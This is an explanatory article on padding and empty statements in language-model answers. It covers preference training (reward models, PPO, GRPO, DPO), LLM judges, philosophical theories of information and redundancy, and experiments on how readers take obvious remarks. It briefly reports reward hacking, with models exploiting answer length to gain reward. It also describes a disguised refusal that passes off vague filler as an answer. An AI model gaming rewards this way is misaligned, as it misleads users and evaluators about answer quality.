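# Informational vacuity and padding in language model outputs

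## Padding in model answers and how assistants are trained

Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write more than a question needs. Some of the excess is padding, which is text an editor could cut without loss to the reader. Much padding consists of empty statements, which add nothing useful to what the context, common knowledge or the rest of the answer already gives. Padding takes time to read and costs money, because providers usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word). *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) includes restated prompts, generic caveats and stock openings such as "Great question!" among the forms of padding.

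An invented exchange contains most of these. A user writes, "The museum opens only from Tuesday to Sunday. Can I visit on Monday?" and the model replies in seven sentences.

| Sentence in the reply | What the user gets from it |
|---|---|
| "Great question." | Praise, and nothing about the museum |
| "You want to know whether you can visit on Monday." | The user's own question, turned into a statement |
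| "No, it is closed on Mondays." | The answer |
| "This means that you cannot visit that day." | A consequence that anyone draws at once from the answer |
| "It is open from Tuesday to Sunday." | The fact with which the user began |
| "Opening hours can depend on many factors." | A remark that fits nearly every museum, shop and office |
| "Planning ahead is always a good idea." | Advice that everybody knows already |

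Six of the 47 words answer the question. The other 41 are not false, which is part of the difficulty: a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. They also fail in different ways. "It is open from Tuesday to Sunday" looks informative until one rereads the user's message. "This means that you cannot visit that day" is redundant only because of the sentence before it. "Opening hours can depend on many factors" repeats nothing at all; it is just too general to be wrong. (Even the useful sentence follows from what the user wrote. It is useful because the user had not drawn the conclusion, or wanted someone to confirm it, so a test that kept only logically new statements would throw out the answer along with the padding.)

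### Length and emptiness

A reply's length does not show whether it is padded. Suppose the user had asked how to get from the station to the museum in a wheelchair, and the reply was: "Leave the station by the north exit, because the south exit has no lift. Take tram 4 for five stops, to Market Square. The main entrance has eleven steps; the step-free door is on Mill Lane, and staff open it when you ring. The lift inside is out of order until June, so you will only reach the ground floor." At 60 words, this is longer than the padded reply, but a visitor who missed any one of its sentences could end up stuck. Answering the Monday question with "It depends" would take only two words and tell the user nothing.

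Real answers tend to mix useful content with padding. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes an answer about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin. The answer begins with the claim that nobody can accurately predict the result, goes through the ball's size, weight and density, the speed and the distance, and ends with a range of outcomes from a pumpkin knocked to the ground to a pumpkin obliterated. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. The answer therefore includes the right outcome, but a reader can't tell which one it is.

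A long answer can contain both useful detail and padding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training methods described below, presents two answers about sleeping better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a dark, quiet room. The other is a long formatted list that adds useful advice, such as getting five to ten minutes of morning light and what to do when lying awake, but it ends with a redundant summary. Penalizing the longer answer for its word count would penalize the useful additions along with the padding. Borisov and colleagues therefore compare each answer with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and enough for the question.

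Reducing padding therefore raises two questions. Can emptiness be measured separately from length? And does training against emptiness work, or does it only make answers shorter? Answering the second question requires some knowledge of how developers make an assistant.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web. Researchers call it a base model at this stage, and it tends to continue questions rather than answer them. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Later training can shorten a model's output as well as lengthen it, and Lambert gives an example in which the output became much shorter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, names George W. Bush and then continues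 through executive orders, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full assistant training, gives only his name and the dates of his two terms.

The first step of that later training is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to prompts, and developers train the base model to predict those answers token by token. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors' answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens on prompts from the contractors and 39 on prompts from customers, so imitating them would not by itself have taught a model to write long-winded answers.

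Comparing answers is easier than writing good ones, so the next step collects comparisons. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and people choose between them. Each choice gives a preference pair, made up of a preferred answer, $y_w$, and a rejected one, $y_l$. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. This makes the signal noisy, and most comparisons had only one judge.

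Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer, to turn such choices into scores. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

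Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

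The formula compares whole answers, so when a contractor prefers the seven-sentence museum reply to a bare "No", perhaps because it sounds friendlier, the data don't show which sentence decided the choice. Only other pairs, in which friendliness, correctness and length don't all go together, can correct the impression that all seven sentences made the answer better. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the reward model as a lossy compression of many human criteria into one number. They consider exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common way for models to gain reward without giving better answers.

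OpenAI's instructions to raters for the final InstructGPT evaluations said that a helpful answer should not ramble or repeat information from the question. Ouyang and colleagues still list long, hedging answers to simple questions among the model's remaining faults. They suspect that asking contractors to reward epistemic humility contributed to the problem.

### Training on the reward

In the last step of the classic recipe, the fine-tuned model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written $\pi$. It maximises

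$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, so an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to increase the reward. Developers need a constraint like this because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data.

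How much a small flaw in the reward can matter follows from the exact solution of this problem, which Rafailov and colleagues give as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that the reference model produces equally often, and let the padded one score 0.1 higher for no good reason. As a prediction of human choice the difference is trivial, 52.5 per cent against 47.5. But with $\beta=0.1$ the ideal policy writes the padded answer 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta=0.02$ about 148 times as often. Actual training stops well before that ideal, though it moves in the same direction. Nor is the KL penalty aimed at padding. It makes unusual text expensive, and "Great question" may not be unusual at all.

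The algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which commonly runs with a further model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant without a critic, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become common in training for mathematics and other reasoning. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, 64 in that paper. Each answer $o_i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is its standing within the group:

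$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the basic version every token of an answer gets the same advantage, and the policy maximises the average, over the $G$ answers in the group, of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

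where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $o_i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update. For the study of padding the factor to notice is $1/n_i$, the division by the number of tokens. An advantage of +1 or −1 on an answer of 60 tokens weighs a sixtieth on each token, and on an answer of eight tokens an eighth.

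GRPO can use a learned reward model or a simple rule, such as a check of the final result. Training against such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A check that scores only correctness does not penalize padding. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the museum question, all correct, some of six words and some of 47. They earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group provides no training signal apart from the KL term.

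Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model altogether. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the ideal policy for $r$, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and insert this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on a fixed set of preference pairs:

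$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step aims to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint holds implicitly because the reference model stays in the formula. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs less compute, but it uses the same human choices. If those choices favoured padded answers, the policy learns that bias directly, without a separate reward model that anyone could inspect.

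Developers now combine these methods. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 was trained with roughly a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million preference pairs, and a short run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts, and notes that the preference stage substantially raised the model's "chattiness". For several recent systems, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers train separate specialist models for different skills and then teach a single model to match them all. Recipes vary considerably, and the details for the leading commercial assistants are not public.

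### Win rates and LLM judges

Evaluators often test whether training has improved a model by comparing it with a baseline. They give both models the same prompts, have someone choose the better answer to each, and report the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer was preferred. In the InstructGPT evaluations, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in the prompt, the figure fell to 71 per cent, so a win rate means little without its baseline. A win rate also doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was or why it was chosen. An answer chosen because it is correct counts the same as one chosen because it opens with a compliment.

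Human judges are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question and both answers and picks the better one. These judges have biases too. Borisov and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 favoured longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality. They also cite a length-controlled win rate, which statistically removes the effect of length.

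The same sort of judge can also supply the preference pairs for training, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Wang and colleagues write that the mathematics stays the same, but the policy inherits another model's blind spots instead of human raters'. If a judge that favours padding both labels the training pairs and grades the finished model, padding will raise the win rate and make the model look improved.

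## What makes a statement empty

Counting padding, or training a model to avoid it, requires first deciding which statements are empty. Philosophers worked on that question long before chatbots existed. Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel looked at how many possibilities a statement rules out, Robert Stalnaker looked at what the people in a conversation already take for granted, and Paul Grice looked at the purpose of the conversation.

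### Counting what a statement rules out

Claude Shannon designed his mathematical theory of communication, in the late 1940s, to measure how improbable a signal is, regardless of what it means. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) set out to measure the content of sentences instead in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. On their account, a statement is informative because it excludes ways the world might have been. They imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so there are 64 possible results. "The first person is male and young, and the second is female and young" fits four of these and excludes the other 60.

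The museum's opening days work the same way. Each of the seven days can be open or closed, so there are 128 possible timetables. Let $m(s)$ be the share of them in which a statement $s$ is true. (Carnap and Bar-Hillel allow other weightings, but equal shares are the simplest.) They define two measures:

$$\mathrm{cont}(s)=1-m(s),\qquad \mathrm{inf}(s)=-\log_2 m(s)$$

The content measure, cont, is the share of possibilities that a statement excludes. The information measure, inf, is the statement's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. It rises by one bit each time the remaining possibilities halve.

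| Statement | Timetables left, of 128 | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is open from Tuesday to Sunday" (Monday left open) | 2 | 0.984 | 6 |
| "It is closed on Mondays" | 64 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "It is open on at least one day of the week" | 127 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| "Either it is open on Mondays or it isn't" | 128 | 0 | 0 |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because each gives odd results in some cases. If someone reads out the timetable day by day, the content measure gives the first day 1/2, the next 1/4 and the one after that 1/8, although each day is as much news as the last. The information measure gives every day one bit, but its scores for separate statements may not add up to their score together. Suppose an object has one of 64 profiles. One statement narrows these to 32, and another narrows them to a different 32, with only one profile on both lists. Each statement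 alone carries one bit, but together they identify the object, which takes six bits. Adding up separate scores for the sentences of an answer can therefore give a badly wrong total.

What matters for padding is the information that a statement adds to what the receiver knows already. If $e$ stands for that knowledge, then

$$\mathrm{inf}(s\mid e)=\mathrm{inf}(s\wedge e)-\mathrm{inf}(e)=-\log_2\frac{m(s\wedge e)}{m(e)}$$

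When $e$ entails $s$, meaning $s$ must be true if $e$ is, the fraction equals one and $s$ adds no information. The museum's visitor began by saying that it opens only from Tuesday to Sunday, which leaves one timetable out of 128. "It is open from Tuesday to Sunday" would give a stranger six bits but gives this user none. "Opening hours can depend on many factors" fits all 128 timetables, so it would give even a stranger no information about the opening days. The one sentence the user needed, "No, it is closed on Mondays", also scores zero, because it follows from what the user had already said.

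### What both sides already take for granted

The formula leaves open what belongs in $e$. For conversations, *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) starts with the beliefs that the participants share and know they share: everyone believes the proposition, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The possible worlds in which all the shared beliefs are true make up the context set, $C$. When the others accept an assertion, its content joins the common ground (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Assertion*), so an accepted assertion of $p$ replaces $C$ with $C\cap p$. This removes the worlds in which $p$ is false. If $C$ contains no such worlds, it doesn't change. If $p$ is false in every world in $C$, no world remains, and someone has to give up something they had taken for granted.

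The context set shrinks as a reply goes on, so a sentence that would have been informative at the start can be empty by the end. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who says "I have two cats". "One is orange" is a sensible continuation, while "I have a cat" adds nothing. The order of sentences also matters. If the user had not mentioned the opening days, "You can't visit on Monday" followed by "The museum is closed on Mondays" would give a fact and then the reason for it. In the reverse order, the second sentence would be redundant.

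Common ground can differ from what the reader knows. Stalnaker defines a speaker's presuppositions as what the speaker believes to be common belief, and speakers can be mistaken about that. A pharmacist and a teenager might type the same question about ibuprofen, and an assistant that has only the prompt can't tell which one is asking. A sentence explaining what the drug is for may be padding for the pharmacist but still tell the teenager something new.

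### What the exchange is for

"The building dates from 1911" could be true, new to the user and no help at all. To explain what is wrong with it one has to bring in the purpose of the conversation. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argues that people normally expect each other to contribute what the accepted purpose of an exchange requires at that stage, and he spells this out in four groups of maxims:

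- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

He draws comparisons with practical tasks. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't need an oven cloth yet, though they may need one later.

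Grice was unsure about the Quantity maxim that forbids saying too much. Excess information might waste time without really breaching cooperation, but it can also raise side issues and mislead hearers who assume it has a point. He suspected that the maxim of relevance already covered such cases. He also thought that people judge long-windedness more mildly than saying something one believes to be false.

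Grice puts brevity under Manner, which concerns how something is said, while Quantity and Relation concern what is said. His example of verbosity is a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" closely matching the score of a song, when "sang" would have done. The reviewer chose the longer wording to imply that the singing was dreadful. A reference for a philosophy post that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance is short, and both facts may be news to the appointing committee, but it leaves out everything the committee wants to know.

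Merrill and colleagues describe a formal model of a speaker who follows some of these maxims. Having said $x$, the speaker says $y$ with a probability that depends on what $y$ tells the listener and on what it costs:

$$p(y\mid x,w)\propto e^{\,i(y\mid x,w)-c(y)}$$

$w$ stands for beliefs, $i$ for the information that $y$ conveys to the listener, and $c$ for the cost, which rises with length and complexity. A long sentence can convey enough information to outweigh its cost, but an empty one conveys none. Real writers are less strict, and Merrill and colleagues found sentences in books, news and reviews that the preceding text entails. Their formula has no separate term for relevance, which Grice found very difficult to define.

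An example from Carnap and Bar-Hillel suggests a partial measure of relevance. Jones takes an intelligence test, and the probabilities that he is bright, average or dull are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The probability of a middling score is 1/2, so learning that he got one gives one bit of information. But in this example bright, average and dull people are all equally likely to get a middling score, so the result doesn't change the three probabilities and gives no information about Jones's intelligence. On this approach, a detail is relevant to a question if it changes the probabilities of the possible answers, so a building's age is irrelevant to whether one can visit it on Monday.

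This measure can undervalue useful information because people ask narrower questions than they need answered. "The museum will also be closed this Tuesday, for a public holiday" has no bearing on a question about Monday, but a user who is about to postpone the visit by a day needs to know it. Grice compares information to money because people often give either one without knowing what the recipient will do with it.

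### Seven kinds of empty statement

Together these criteria separate seven ways a statement can fail to tell its reader anything useful. The table lists them in order of how much knowledge it takes to recognise them, from least to most.

| Kind | Example in a reply to the museum question | What one has to know to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | "Either the museum is open on Mondays or it isn't." | The meaning of the sentence |
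| Repetition | "To summarise, the museum is closed on Mondays." | The earlier sentences of the reply |
| Restatement of the prompt | "It is open from Tuesday to Sunday." | The user's message |
| Consequence of earlier sentences | "This means that you cannot visit that day." | The earlier sentences, and what the reader easily infers from them |
| Common knowledge | "Planning ahead is always a good idea." | What the reader already believes |
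| Claim too general to exclude anything | "Opening hours can depend on many factors." | The alternatives between which the reader is trying to decide |
| True but irrelevant detail | "The building dates from 1911." | What the reader wants the answer for |

A reader can identify repetition or restatement from the text alone, so automatic entailment checks have the best chance of detecting these. Rereading the text won't show whether the user cares about a detail such as the age of a building.

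Even a tautology can convey a message. Grice regards "War is war" as totally uninformative at the literal level, but a hearer can work out what the speaker meant by asking why they chose that particular tautology. The museum example conveys no such message unless it is sarcastic.

Claims that are too general are often better replaced with specific ones than cut. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine a New Yorker who calls the weather warm above 75°F, cold below 40°F and temperate in between. After the New Yorker moves to San Francisco, almost every report is "temperate", which is true but uninteresting. They propose a finer scale, whose middle category covers only 50°F to 60°F. Likewise, "Opening hours can depend on many factors" might be a clumsy attempt to say something useful, such as "From November to March it closes at four".

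"Great question" is not in the table because it states almost nothing. Carnap and Bar-Hillel deal only with declarative sentences, and Grice leaves maxims such as "Be polite" outside his scheme. An editor may still cut the phrase as padding.

### Falsehood, uncertainty and refusal

A false statement can exclude many possibilities. "The museum is open on Mondays until six", if the museum is closed on Mondays, is specific enough to send the user to a locked door. Carnap and Bar-Hillel count a false sentence that excludes many possibilities as highly informative. By their definition, a contradiction carries infinite information because it is false in every possible case. A developer who rewarded a model for information in this sense, without checking for truth, would reward it for making things up.

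The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a different approach by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that only true content counts as information. He measures how far a true statement $\sigma$ is from describing the relevant situation exactly. With that distance written $\Theta(\sigma)$, the statement's informativeness is

$$\iota(\sigma)=1-\Theta(\sigma)^2$$

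An exact description has a distance of 0 and scores 1, and a tautology has a distance of 1 and scores 0. False statements lie on the opposite side of the exact description from vague ones, with contradictions at −1. The encyclopedia also gives an example of why vagueness and error need separate treatment. If 200 guests are coming to an event, "201 guests" is false and "between 100 and 200" is true, but a caterer would rather have the false figure. A practical drawback of Floridi's measure is that one has to know the exact answer, and agree on how much detail it should contain, before scoring anything.

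An honest statement of uncertainty can be informative even when it looks empty. In one of Grice's dialogues, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the traveller needs, but the speaker could be more precise only by guessing, which would break the maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. The hearer can therefore infer that the speaker doesn't know the town. "I don't know whether the museum opens on Easter Monday" is useful in the same way, because the user learns what is unknown and has a reason to telephone. A list of every conceivable outcome, like the InstructGPT answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin, sounds cautious but doesn't make clear what is known and what isn't.

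A refusal also withholds what the user asked for, but openly. Grice calls this opting out, gives the example "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed", and distinguishes it from quietly violating a maxim, which can mislead. When a speaker opts out, the hearer knows that something is being withheld and can ask someone else. If an assistant answers a question about a lethal dose with three sentences on how bodies differ, it has also refused, but the user may mistake those sentences for the best available answer.

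### When the right answer follows from the question

"No, it is closed on Mondays" scores zero because of the definition, so a better calculation would not change the result. The problem is worse for mathematics. Carnap and Bar-Hillel state that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no semantic information. Neither does the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point, for someone who has Euclid's axioms. A truth of arithmetic holds in every possible case, so stating it excludes none. By the same reasoning, the false statement "17 × 19 = 333" excludes every case, which makes it infinitely informative.

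The conclusion of a valid argument never goes beyond the premises, yet people learn things from proofs. Philosophers, following the logician Jaakko Hintikka, call this the scandal of deduction. Hintikka extended Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory from their very simple language to general predicate logic and tried to solve the problem there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his attempt "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

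Carnap and Bar-Hillel's own reply was that their measure describes an ideal receiver with a perfect memory, who knows all of logic and mathematics and has already drawn every consequence of the facts in hand. They compare this receiver to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful even though no actual gas matches it. For real people, they write, the information in a mathematical truth might be "rather high", and they call this psychological information. Applying the ideal measure requires only a list of the facts the receiver knows, but for a real person one would also have to know which conclusions that person has already drawn, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel offer no way to find out.

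Stalnaker's formal model contains the same idealisation. In it, people believe whatever is true in every world compatible with their beliefs, so they believe everything that follows from those beliefs. He is more careful when he describes an actual exchange. Two people are sitting in a room when the power fails. If both take it for granted that the clocks stop when the lights go out, it becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped, because Stalnaker counts the "obvious consequences" of a new shared fact as shared too. This would make "The clocks have stopped" redundant without making every theorem redundant. But to tell whether a statement is redundant, one would then need to know what is obvious to the people in the room as well as what they believe.

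Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, count a statement as redundant if a reader can infer it automatically from world knowledge or shared context. In their example "John went grocery shopping. He paid the cashier!", the second sentence does not follow logically, since John may have stolen the groceries, but most readers will have assumed it already. Readers' automatic inferences therefore leave out some logical consequences, such as the product of 17 and 19, and include some things that do not follow logically, such as John paying. They note that background knowledge differs from reader to reader, so in their experiments on how people interpret such sentences they used routines that nearly everyone knows. This approach requires knowing about typical readers but not the individual reader, and it works for grocery shopping but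 would not work for organic chemistry. Their definition also counts anything the preceding text entails as redundant, which, taken literally, makes the product of 17 and 19 redundant too.

The most promising test, then, is whether this reader could easily have supplied the statement unaided. It needs some care, because a chain of easy steps can still be hard to find. For example, 17 times 19 can be worked out in two steps: 17 times 20 is 340, and 340 minus 17 is 323. Anyone who reads the first step can manage the second, so a test that compared each line only with the one before it would count the result as empty, along with nearly everything in a longer solution. The result has to be compared with the question, which remained open until that line. In the museum reply, "No, it is closed on Mondays" settled the question, and "This means that you cannot visit that day" was then easy to infer.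 Whether the step about 340 is padding depends on the reader, since a schoolchild may need it and an accountant probably doesn't.

Someone who asks a question usually needs the direct answer, although a teacher who sets 17 × 19 as an exercise already knows the product. It is much harder to tell from the question whether the reader needs the rest of the reply. For example, a user who asks "Can I visit the museum on Monday?" may or may not know that museums often stop admitting people before they close.

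## What redundant text does for readers and to them

People use redundant sentences even when they have business to settle, which suggests that these sentences aren't simply waste. Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, studied calls to a Philadelphia radio show on which a host, Harry, gave financial advice. A caller named Ray asked whether his mother's income from a certificate of deposit meant he couldn't claim her as a dependant. Harry said that it did. Ray repeated, "It does," and Harry added, "Yup, that knocks her out," though neither remark gave either man a new fact.

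Walker counts an utterance as informationally redundant if something already said in the conversation entails, presupposes or implies it. She later reported in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* that about 12 per cent of utterances in 55 calls to the show were redundant in this sense. She assigns them three functions, which she calls attitude, consequence and attention.

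Ray's echo belongs under attitude because it shows Harry how Ray has taken his answer. Stalnaker's common ground grows when the others accept an assertion, but the speaker needs evidence that they have, and Walker ranks the kinds of evidence. "Uh huh" shows only that the listener is paying attention. Repeating the words also shows that the listener heard them, and a paraphrase shows what the listener took them to mean. When another caller said that his wife's parents had no other children, Harry replied, "Your wife is an only child," which let the caller correct any misunderstanding.

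Consequence utterances spell out what follows from earlier remarks. Harry told one caller that a retirement account was open only to people without an existing pension plan. The caller said his employer had one, and Harry then told him he wasn't eligible for 1981. The caller could have worked this out himself, but perhaps not immediately while he was on the telephone and thinking about his next question.

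The attention function is to bring a known fact to mind when someone needs it. Walker's example is a person who says, "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter," to a colleague who already knows the route well. Similarly, Harry advised a woman to take a lump sum of about $17,000 instead of $125.45 a month. "You're only getting 1500 a year," he said, and added that she could easily earn 10 per cent on the lump sum. She could have worked out the yearly figure herself, but hearing it with the advice showed her why it mattered.

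Callers might also repeat things because silence is awkward on the radio, or because they are asking a question. Walker checked 171 redundant utterances from 24 calls. Only 28 had the rising intonation of a question, and although 50 drew a reply such as "right", none drew a denial. If callers were stalling, the utterances would probably cluster with false starts, pauses or "uhh", but they did not. This is reasonable evidence that the repetition has a purpose, but weaker evidence for the particular functions, which Walker inferred from where the utterances occur and how they sound, without measuring what the listeners understood.

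An assistant that restates the question does roughly what Ray did, with less reason. The answer "No, it is closed on Mondays" already shows that the model understood the museum question. Restating does help, though, when a question has two plausible readings. If a user asks whether the museum is open on 5/6, "On 5 June, yes" lets an American who meant 6 May spot the mistake.

### When readers are told the obvious

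Even a true sentence can leave readers with a false belief if it is redundant. Kravtchenko and Demberg ran three experiments, each with 700 people, using 24 short stories about everyday routines. In one story, John's roommate Susan tells another roommate that John has just been grocery shopping and that he paid the cashier. Participants then rated how often John usually pays, on a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other participants rated the same story without Susan's remark, so nobody's first rating could influence a second.

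The experiments differed only in how Susan introduced the obvious fact. These are the average ratings across the stories:

| Form of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

Readers apparently assumed that Susan had a reason for mentioning the payment, and concluded that John doesn't always pay. When the story began by explaining that John is usually broke and often leaves without paying, her remark told readers something new, and its first two forms barely changed the ratings, which stayed between 45 and 48. Readers also didn't lower their estimate of how often John buys apples when Susan mentioned apples, which are an ordinary thing to mention. The drop tended to be larger for more routine activities. Even at a rating of 72, though,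 readers still expected John to pay most of the time.

The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a user asks for directions to the museum, and the reply ends, "Oh, and the front door will be unlocked during opening hours." The user might reasonably wonder whether the door is sometimes locked during those hours. But the experiments used remarks between friends, and people who expect chatbots to state the obvious may infer nothing from such a remark. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that some readers decide the speaker is odd or uncooperative. A reader who has decided that about an assistant may skim past the one unusual caution that matters.

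### Why people write sentences that follow from earlier ones

Merrill and colleagues examined redundancy in ordinary writing, starting from a prediction that turned out to be wrong. In 2022, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had argued that speakers who weigh information against effort would hardly ever say a sentence that their previous words entail. If people write this way, the probability that one sentence follows another carries information about entailment, and a perfect language model would learn that information just by learning to predict text.

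For a sentence $x$ followed by a sentence $y$, their argument yields this test:

$$\hat{E}(x,y)=\big[\log p(xy)-\log p(x\,\mathrm{end})\big]-\big[\log p(yy)-\log p(y\,\mathrm{end})\big]$$

The first bracket compares continuing from $x$ to $y$ with stopping after $x$, and it depends on both the length of $y$ and the information $y$ adds. The second bracket makes the same comparison for $y$ said twice in a row. The repeat is just as long and certainly redundant, so subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of length and leaves the information that $y$ adds after $x$. After "I have two cats", "I have a cat" should score about zero and "One is orange" should score higher.

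Merrill and colleagues tried the test in 2024 with probabilities from a range of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, on four large collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. The score separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but entailed sentences generally scored higher, the opposite of what the test predicted. The reversal was clearer in models that predicted text better. Some artificial examples, such as those built around "and" and "or", still followed the prediction.

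To find out why, the researchers looked for entailed sentences in books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and an online question-and-answer site. They took runs of six sentences and used two automatic classifiers to check whether the first five entailed the sixth. They kept only cases on which both classifiers agreed, then removed errors by hand. Entailed sentences made up 0.24 per cent of the Wikipedia sample and 1.88 per cent of one news collection. Both shares are well above what the researchers estimated for a speaker who always avoided redundancy, who would produce such a sentence less than once in about 20,000.

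About 44 per cent of the cases examined were repetitions, and about 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then wrote, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another described watery oysters at length before calling them fairly disappointing. A Wikipedia article on an extinct animal ruled out one classification step by step, then stated the one that remained.

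Merrill and colleagues tested whether people repeat things in case the reader missed them. They used a version of the formula in which $x$ appears several times, which should have restored the predicted direction if this were the cause, but it didn't. They think explanation is a more likely reason. A conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so a writer may prefer to give both, even though the reasons already entail the conclusion. They offer this as a preliminary account, and it doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have contributed to the reversal.

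The corpus examples are the more useful result for detecting padding. An entailment checker would flag both the line about the lemon and the conclusion about the extinct animal, but a reader could do without the line about the lemon much more easily.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Extra text can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

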